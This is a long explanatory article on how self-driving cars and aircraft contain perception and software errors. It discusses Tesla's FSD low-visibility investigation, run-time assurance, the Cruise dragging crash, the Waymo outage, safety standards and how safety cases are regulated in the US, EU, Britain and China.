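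The investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA found that in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

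In those further crashes, both the driving software and its monitor failed. The monitor's purpose and NHTSA's questions about its training data suggest that it also works from camera images. If so, the two failures probably had a shared cause. Radar would have provided separate evidence in fog or dust.

A warning just before impact is almost useless. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 117 metres to stop, so a warning about a stopped car must come at least 3.7 seconds before impact. In fog that limits visibility to 100 metres, a monitor that reacts only when the driving software has trouble with a particular car will therefore be too late, so it has to respond to the fog itself.

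Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Affecting a crash is not the same as preventing it, and Tesla identified no possible benefit in the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

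The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying every crash with FSD engaged. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how many true and false alarms two versions of the monitor produced, how many degraded scenes they missed, and what thresholds they used. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then to alert the driver. Together, the answers would show how Tesla balanced false alarms, misses and delay.

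Another request concerns changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more misses. Tesla had reason to make such changes because it had thousands of reports of unexpected braking.

NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers are more likely to miss a real warning if the alert is quieter, though false alarms will annoy them less. The agency says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. It asks Tesla whether several public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

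Tesla's public defence has been mainly technical. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Using the sensor's raw light measurements could plausibly preserve detail that image processing discards. It would probably help less in thick fog or dust, which scatter or block the light before it reaches the camera.

Much of the evidence is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire reply, so no public version exists. Tesla argued that releasing its answers on reduced visibility would cause "substantial competitive harm". This argument is weaker for data on how often the monitor fails to warn a driver than for source code or training methods, where it may be true.

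NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those on individual crashes and false braking. The rest were due on 12 August. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs to mid-October 2026 and shows no recall from the investigation and no closure of it.

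## Limiting the harm when an error gets through

A vehicle needs a safer action to take when a monitor raises an alarm, and other safeguards to prevent injury when the monitor misses an error. Engineers rely on simple backup software, fixed safety margins, extra sensors and people. Backup software often uses the same inputs as the system it protects, so one false input can cause both to fail, and people often have too little time to act.

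### Handing control to a simpler system

*Run-time assurance* is a design in which a simple, verified backup takes over when a complex component leaves safe limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as a filter between whatever chooses an action and the machinery that carries it out. The *Simplex architecture*, one common form, works like this:

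1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action.
2. A monitor works out whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes through unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, the backup takes over, for example by braking as hard as possible.
5. The complex controller regains control once the vehicle is back within safe limits or, in some designs, once it meets a stricter condition.

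The monitor has to look ahead because a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not crashed yet but which no backup can save. A car approaching a wall at 50 km/h that can brake at 7 m/s² needs 13.8 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers another 1.4 metres between checks. The backup must therefore take over while the wall is at least 15.2 metres away, and a little earlier to allow for any delay in the brakes. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup may circle in clear air instead.

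Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switching rule and the backup. This work doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and they don't have to repeat it each time they retrain a network, which makes the design attractive for learned components. The standards body ASTM International describes the design for aircraft in its practice F3269. But the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor has correct information about the vehicle and its surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model, and they don't present the design as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

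The F-16 fighter has a well-documented system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects against human error by taking control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed three times for him to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

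Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, so the two counts probably date from different times. Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, but there isn't much doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The 98 per cent figure deserves more caution than the saves, because the laboratory helped to develop the system.

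According to Air Combat Command, one requirement for Auto GCAS is that it activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Intervening earlier would be safer in a dive but would interfere with deliberate low flying. Auto GCAS can intervene late because the ground doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance. A car's backup system has a harder task because it relies on sensors and perception software to detect pedestrians, and these may be making the error the backup is supposed to contain.

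### A correct rule with a false distance

Engineers can also write the safe limits as explicit driving rules. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced a widely discussed set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rule for following another car gives a minimum gap *d*:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time *ρ* to react, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or more, while the car in front can brake at up to *B*. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers while reacting, the third is its stopping distance, and the last is the stopping distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

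Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² (*a*) during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² (*b*), while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² (*B*). The car behind covers 7.2 metres while reacting and 27.7 metres while braking, and the car in front needs 12.1 metres to stop. The minimum gap is therefore about 23 metres.

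The calculated gap depends heavily on the chosen values. If engineers assume the car behind will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks to about 14 metres, which could be too short on a wet road. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) notes that the calculation requires known reaction times and limits on acceleration and braking.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies that, given those values, the rule is safe for two cars in the same lane, whether they are driving in the same direction or towards each other. According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), RSS aims to ensure that a car doesn't cause an accident, but the car may still be involved in one.

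The proof also assumes that the measured gap is correct. Suppose the car in front is 15 metres away but the software reports 30. The reported gap exceeds the 23-metre minimum, so the rule does not require braking. If the car in front then brakes as hard as it can, the car behind hits it at about 29 km/h, even with the reaction time and braking that the formula assumes. The car behind may well respond later than that, because the false distance also delays when the rule requires braking.

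Engineers can allow for small errors in measured distance. If the reported distance could be 2 metres too long, they can add 2 metres to the required gap. This doesn't help when the software misses a car entirely, because it then has no car to keep a gap from. If the software reports a phantom car 10 metres ahead, the gap requirement would make the vehicle brake on an empty road.

### Why a second channel adds less than it seems

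One defence against a false report is a second channel that can detect the hazard by itself. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, hours. But if 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both channels, they fail together once in 10,000 × 100, or 1 million, hours, which is 100 times as often.

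| Channels | No shared causes | 0.1% of failures shared | 1% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Three | 1 in 1 trillion hours | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

The table assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, so a third channel adds almost nothing once shared causes account for most joint failures. An aircraft could meet the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours only if no more than one failure in 100,000 had a shared cause, however many channels it carried. The table's percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to measure because joint failures are rare. Reducing shared causes is usually a better use of effort than adding another channel.

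This arithmetic is relevant to a long dispute over sensors in cars. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar. One argument for using only cameras is that people drive mainly by sight, and signs, signals and lane markings are designed to be seen. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can fit them to millions of cars and collect far more driving data for training. A second type of sensor adds cost and complexity, and it creates conflicts between readings that the software may resolve wrongly, as it may have done in the Cruise bus crash.

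The argument for using several types of sensor is that cameras share weaknesses. In thick fog, eight cameras provide little more information than one. Radar can often detect a vehicle through the fog, and lidar measures distance directly, whereas a camera system has to infer it. The crashes in NHTSA's unfinished low-visibility investigation of Tesla are the kind of failure we would expect if this argument is right.

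Comparing the two companies' crash rates wouldn't settle the dispute, because only Full Self-Driving has a driver supervising it. Using different types of sensor seems better for limiting harm, because it removes some shared causes of error. But the benefit depends on what the software does when their readings conflict. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it catches more real hazards but also does more phantom braking.

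### A fallback that made an injury worse

A vehicle that can't continue safely tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is usually a stop. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that despite its name, this condition needn't have the lowest possible risk, and that the SAE document defining the term explicitly excludes safety from its scope. His example is a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian while trying to reach a minimal risk condition.

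On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent's timeline measures time from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

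| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Cruise's software planned the second movement. It chose its response to a collision based on severity, which it estimated partly from the location of the impact. The software wrongly recorded a side impact, so instead of an emergency stop, which would have kept the car still, it chose the less severe response of pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software's map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

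Exponent traced the false side-impact detection to the object track from just before the collision. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the track put her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car also failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference to what happened next because the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

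The choice of fallback therefore relied on the same poor tracking that had contributed to the collision. In terms of the redundancy calculation, one cause made both layers fail. A check based on different evidence, the rotation of the wheels, eventually stopped the car. Koopman writes that without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision, but wrote in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which came two seconds earlier. Those statements are hard to reconcile, and Koopman relies on the calculation. Exponent was clearer about the dragging, concluding that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have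 driven on without investigating.

Koopman argues that a car which has probably just hit a pedestrian, and has then lost track of her, should not move without approval from remote staff. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to install software that keeps them stationary after a similar crash, according to Fortune (2023). This is a good remedy because it doesn't depend on the car locating the person. But keeping many cars stationary in live traffic causes problems too.

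### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo robotaxis stopped at the signals with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve round them. According to Mission Local (2025), Waymo announced shortly after 7 p.m. that it had suspended service, and its cars were back on the roads the next afternoon.

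Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during that Saturday's outage. But the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and those waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

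An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and each moving car meets a dark signal every two minutes. If they request help at one signal in ten, they send 40 requests a minute, and staff who can answer 60 a minute keep up. If they request help at one signal in five, they send 80 a minute and a queue forms. The queue grows until about 200 cars are stopped, at which point the 600 still moving send only 60 requests a minute. Each stopped car then waits more than three minutes for an answer. Waymo hasn't said how many of its cars waited or for how long.

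Asking for help is sensible for one car but becomes dangerous when the same problem affects the whole fleet. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that research on run-time assurance has concentrated on local safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission. Fleets need a still broader check that counts how many cars are already stopped nearby. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

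Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some human checks at junctions where other drivers may be confused. During the outage, Waymo also directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Parking at the kerb is a better minimal risk condition than stopping in a junction, provided the car can get there without a collision.

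### People as the backup

A person can recognise a situation the software has no rule for, but only if they are paying attention and have time to act. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB cited decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring reliable automation. Boeing's expectations of 737 MAX pilots were also badly wrong. In its analysis of the Cruise crash, Exponent cites research in which even attentive drivers took an average of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to an expected hazard, and about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night.

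Avride, a company that tests automated cars in Texas, always keeps an operator in the driver's seat. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes involving Avride cars in Dallas and Austin. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the automated driving system was in control in all 16 crashes while an operator supervised. Videos show cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

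All of Avride's cars carry an operator, so every crash happened with one aboard. The crashes show that an operator isn't a sufficient safeguard, although operators may have prevented many others. Only records of their interventions could show how many. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which covers 223 cars, suggests why operators couldn't prevent every crash. In it, Avride says that its software could make a car veer or merge towards a vehicle in the next lane with too little warning for the operator to intervene. If two cars are one metre apart and one drifts towards the other at one metre per second, they touch after one second, which is too soon for even an alert operator with a typical reaction time to prevent it.

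Avride says it corrected the fault with software updates released between January and March and fully installed by 27 April. It says the updates restrict sideways manoeuvres and block lane changes when the software detects a possible conflict. A later update warns the operator of a coming collision. The restrictions are probably more useful than the warning because they don't depend on human reaction time. Both still require the software to detect the conflict, and Avride describes the original fault as inaccurate manoeuvres carried out "with high confidence".

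Remote staff are slower still. In the Cruise crash, they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had started moving again after 1.83 seconds. They could have helped only if the car had stayed stopped until they connected. Remote help therefore suits a car that has stopped somewhere safe and needs guidance, but it can't replace a fast automatic response.

Aviation also does the opposite, using automation to back up a person. Garmin's Autoland can fly a small aircraft to an airport and land it if the pilot is incapacitated. It entered service in 2020, and more than 1,700 aircraft now carry it, according to King Air Magazine.

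Autoland was first used in an emergency on the same day as the San Francisco outage. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, and Autoland activated automatically. FLYING reports that both pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system in control because of the complex flying conditions. The pilot lost contact with air traffic control, according to the FAA statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The aircraft landed safely near Denver. *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that the operator thanked both the pilots and the controllers.

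Because neither pilot was incapacitated, the landing isn't a confirmed save like those credited to Auto GCAS. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. The evidence for Autoland still comes mainly from its testing and certification.

Autoland, however, has advantages that Avride's operators lacked. Software doesn't get bored, even if it goes unused for years, and an aircraft at 23,000 feet usually has many minutes to reach a runway whose position is already in a database. If the pilot is unconscious, even an imperfect automatic landing is far better than none. An operator in a car, by contrast, has to stay alert for hours and then overrule, within about a second, software that is usually right.

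## Showing that a road vehicle is safe enough to deploy

Because no single test or backup shows that a car is safe enough to carry passengers without a driver, the developer has to combine the evidence into an argument. Published standards describe how to build the argument, and the law determines who has to accept it. In the United States that is still mainly the manufacturer, while in the European Union it is a government authority.

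### What the standards ask for

*ISO 26262*, from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with faults, such as a chip that fails or a programming mistake that makes software depart from its specification. Engineers score each resulting hazard on three scales:

- severity of the injuries, from 0 to 3
- exposure, or how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, from 0 to 4
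- controllability, or how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm, from 0 to 3

If no score is zero, the total sets how rigorous the engineering must be, from level A for a total of 7 to level D, the strictest, for a total of 10. Brakes that lock on at motorway speed could kill (3), cars often use motorways (4), and a driver close behind can do little (3), so that hazard is at level D. At that level, random hardware failures should cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. A driverless car will usually get the worst score for controllability, because nobody inside can take over.

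*ISO 21448* (2022) covers harm caused by a system in which nothing has failed. The cause may be a gap in the specification, like Uber's failure to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks, or a limit on performance, like a camera's range in fog. It may also be foreseeable misuse. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance that turns such a gap or limit into a hazard.

This standard matters most for perception errors because they usually come from equipment in good working order. When the Zoox robotaxi drove into smoke, its sensors and processors could all have passed a fault check. Neither investigators nor manufacturers blamed a broken component in the car for any of the road incidents described earlier. But the boundary between this standard and ISO 26262 is blurred for learned components, because a fault is a departure from the specification and nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian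 looks like.

*ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) extends both standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement. Developers have to set safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data suit its intended use, argue from evidence that the component meets the requirements, and keep checking it after release. For example, a reviewer of a network that detects floods might ask how many of the test images show water at night.

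*UL 4600* (2020), an American standard that Koopman helped to write, covers the whole vehicle. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard lists hazards and design issues that the developer must either address or justify not addressing, but it sets no pass marks. It also requires measurements in service that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. Work done under the three ISO documents can supply much of the evidence.

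### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car meets a shallow puddle and drives through it, as in testing | The car meets a flooded fast road, slows and drives on, as Waymo's did in April 2026 |
| Unknown | The car meets something nobody thought of and copes | The car misjudges a pickup towed at an angle, before anyone at Waymo knew that it would |

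Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain, then testing the result. They look for unknown ones by driving on roads, searching in simulation and reviewing incident reports, but finding one makes the car safer only once someone acts on it.

Developers can estimate how often new scenarios will turn up, even though nobody can count the unknown ones, by using a method that Alan Turing devised for codebreaking. If a developer sorts 10,000 unusual events from its test drives into kinds, and 200 kinds occur only once, the chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about 200 in 10,000, or 2 per cent. A fleet that meets 50 unusual events a day would then meet roughly one new kind every day.

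Most of those would be harmless, and the estimate doesn't distinguish them from the dangerous ones. It also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it is of little use for a new city or the first storm of the season. It also depends on how finely the developer divides events into kinds. It is still useful as a warning, because a developer that finds new kinds of events every day hasn't finished looking for them.

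### A safety case for standing water

Waymo hasn't published its safety case for floods, but its recall report gives enough detail to reconstruct a fragment of one.

- **Hazard:** the car enters water deep enough to stall it or carry it away.
- **Triggering condition:** water covers a lane on a higher-speed road, and the software can't be sure that the car can cross.
- **Claim:** the car will not be on such a road when flooding is likely.
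- **Evidence:** the weather controls and map changes that Waymo introduced on 20 April 2026.

The claim depends on knowing about a flood in advance, and a storm in Atlanta on 20 May showed how that can fail. Waymo said that roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory (Quartz, 2026). Waymo uses those notices, among other signals, to prepare its fleet. An empty car got stuck on a flooded road, and Waymo halted its Atlanta service (Claims Journal, 2026). A videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), riding in a Waymo car in the bad weather, spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute journey because the car got stuck three times.

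Waymo said the empty car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", which leaves unclear whether it stopped before the water or in it. The report that it got stuck suggests it stopped in the water, which would mean that both the weather controls and the car's own response failed. If it stopped before the water, only the weather controls failed. The accounts also don't give the road's speed limit. If the limit was low, the car would have been outside the scope of the recall, which would expose a different gap in the claim.

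The recall report's chronology starts on 20 April, but the hazard was known earlier. On 4 April, another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water elsewhere in San Antonio, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Keeping the safety case up to date would have required Waymo to reopen its claim about floods that day, 16 days before the second car was swept away.

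A stronger case would add that the car stops before entering water of unknown depth, a claim that doesn't depend on forecasts. At 40 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², a cautious rate for a wet road, needs 49 metres to stop. The evidence must show that the software recognises floodwater from at least that far away, including at night and in heavy rain. By the 3/*r* rule, about 300 varied trials without a failure would support a claim that the software fails less than once in 100 floods.

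Some risk would remain, depending on how many floods the weather controls miss and how often the car fails to stop at them. In an invented example, the fleet would meet 500 flooded fast roads a year without restrictions, and weather controls prevent 90 per cent of those encounters. If the car fails to stop at one in 100 of the remaining 50, a car enters a flood about once every two years. But the storms that arrive before any warning may also be the ones whose rain hides the water from the sensors. If the car fails to stop at one in ten of those floods, five cars a year drive in. Stopping on a fast road also exposes the car to a collision from behind, so the safety case needs a separate argument about that risk.

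Waymo's later changes follow this pattern. Its alerts now react faster to changing weather, and new software improves the detection of floodwater (CultureMap San Antonio, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026). By mid-October the company had opened the service to everyone in the city (KSAT, *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio*, 2026). Neither report gives a detection distance or a failure rate, so outsiders can't replace the invented numbers with real ones.

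### Who has to be convinced

| Place | Decision before deployment | Level of safety required | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | No federal standard for driving ability | Bills in Congress would require safety cases |
| EU and other users of UN type approval | An authority approves the vehicle type | At least that of a competent human driver | UN rules due in force in January 2027 |
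| Britain | Type approval, then authorisation to self-drive | At least that of careful and competent human drivers | Full system due in 2027 |
| China | Company assessment, safety-case review and tests | At least that of a competent and attentive human driver | Mandatory from 1 July 2027 |

#### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards for features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. NHTSA doesn't approve a car before sale, and no federal standard tests whether software can drive. The agency's main power is to investigate possible defects after sale and seek recalls. States fill part of the gap. The lawyer Adam Raviv notes in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) that some require permits or testing and others prohibit cars without a driver.

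The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to provide a safety case. The January draft called for details of the sensors, the operational design domain, crash avoidance and the handling of pedestrians and cyclists, according to FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026). FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reported that the bill introduced in February would also stop states from banning automated driving systems. The House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the bill that month by 12 votes to 11, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, though the small number of votes suggests that a subcommittee held the vote.

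A bill for driverless trucks has much wider support. The House transport committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May as part of a large highway bill. The truck bill gives the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that a truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) describes this committee vote, although its headline refers to passage by the House.

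The department has also proposed dropping its brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The administration is working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July. Only the behavioural rules would be relevant to perception and planning errors.

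#### The European Union and the United Nations forum

Under *type approval*, a manufacturer can't sell a model until a national authority has examined and approved its design. The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, at first only for small production runs. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. These rules don't cover driver assistance.

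The forum put identical requirements into two treaties with different effects, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Countries that vote for rules under that agreement must consider adopting them into their own law, so the American vote didn't introduce type approval in the United States.

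A UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date about a month after the vote, but January better fits the 1958 agreement, whose members normally get six months to object.

Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, write a safety case, and test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also record safety data and report on performance after release. The rules rely more on these duties than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. That makes sense for perception errors, because a developer can tune its software to pass any fixed set of tests. But it leaves a lot to the judgement of each authority, and in 2026 the forum's experts were still drafting guidance on interpreting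 the rules.

The next revision may cover failures like the San Francisco outage, when many cars needed help at once. In October, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

#### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs both type approval and government authorisation as self-driving. To be authorised, it must be able to travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The Act also creates an independent investigation function and powers to monitor authorised vehicles, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*.

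Much of this is not yet in operation. In June the government opened a consultation on ten safety principles, listed in The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026). Two of them require a car to adapt its driving to road and weather conditions and to operate only within its design limits. A car that slowed for a flood and drove on would probably breach both. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, Parliament still has to approve the final text, and another consultation should follow around the turn of the year.

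Some parts are further ahead. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) explains that in April the government laid before Parliament regulations for permits that let companies run driverless passenger services. In July it laid others that reserve words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised vehicles. The July regulations address what ISO 21448 would class as foreseeable misuse, since a driver who believes the label may stop watching the road.

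"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than average driving, which includes drunk and distracted driving, so it is harder to show that a vehicle meets it. If careful drivers had half the average American death rate, a fleet would need to drive about 550 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it matched them. The draft principles describe behaviour and set no numerical targets, an approach techUK supports. This avoids requiring an impossible number of miles, but two officials could disagree about whether the same driving record meets the standard.

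#### China

China is introducing mandatory requirements for both driver assistance and automated driving. From 1 January 2027, a driver assistance standard will cover single-lane systems, multi-lane systems and those that follow a navigation route. It includes data recording and user training, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), which reports that 70 per cent of new passenger cars in 2026 have such assistance.

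Another standard, mandatory in China from 1 July 2027, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems, including robotaxis. It combines an assessment of the company, a review of the safety case and confirmatory tests. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, it is more detailed than the UN rules and adds a common set of test scenarios. Common scenarios make it easier to compare companies, but developers may tune their software to them. The drafters included 18 vehicle manufacturers and units of Huawei and Baidu. These companies know the technology best, but they have an interest in lenient requirements because they must meet them.

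### Whether to require approval first

The main argument for approval before deployment is that other road users haven't agreed to take part in a test. Regulators usually use their defect powers after something has gone wrong, and NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's low-visibility crashes has run for two years. An authority can also ask basic questions that a company under commercial pressure may avoid. A reviewer who asked Uber how its car would respond to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might have found the problem before the Tempe crash.

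Approval is weaker evidence of safety than the word suggests. An authority has no more test miles than the developer and usually has less expertise. Software also changes after approval, and an update can introduce a new fault, as one did before the Cruise bus collision. The UN rules partly address this by requiring an audit of how the company manages changes, as well as of the vehicle itself. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

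Delay can also lead to deaths. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If automated cars replaced 1 per cent of that driving and were 20 per cent safer, a year's delay would lead to about 80 more deaths. If they were 20 per cent more dangerous, the delay would prevent about 80. Approval is therefore worth the wait only if reviewers can tell whether the cars are safer, which is a reason to spend more on the reviewers' engineers and access to data.

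Mutual recognition spares a manufacturer dozens of separate reviews, but it also means that one lenient authority can approve a car for the roads of every member country. An authority in a dry country might also pay little attention to how a car handles floods. Britain's tenth principle, that designers must take account of the territory where a vehicle will operate, is a sensible safeguard.

### Who should write the safety case

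Developers are best placed to write a safety case, because only they know the design in enough detail. Safety cases also suit technology that changes too fast for fixed rules. They require developers to state their assumptions, which gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. For example, a claim that warnings will arrive before the water is much easier to test than "our cars are safe in floods," and the Atlanta storm tested the claim about warnings.

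Someone who writes a safety case after deciding that the product is safe may simply collect evidence for that conclusion. Charles Haddon-Cave found this in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft and its 14 crew in 2006. The contractor's safety case had missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. A robotaxi company with millions of uneventful miles could easily make the same mistake.

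It is better for the developer to write the safety case than for the regulator to, since the regulator would depend on the company for the facts and might then hesitate to criticise its own work. Somebody else, with access to the raw logs and no stake in the launch date, should then try to refute the case. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment, but a company that pays its assessor can choose a lenient one, so the regulator should at least approve the choice.

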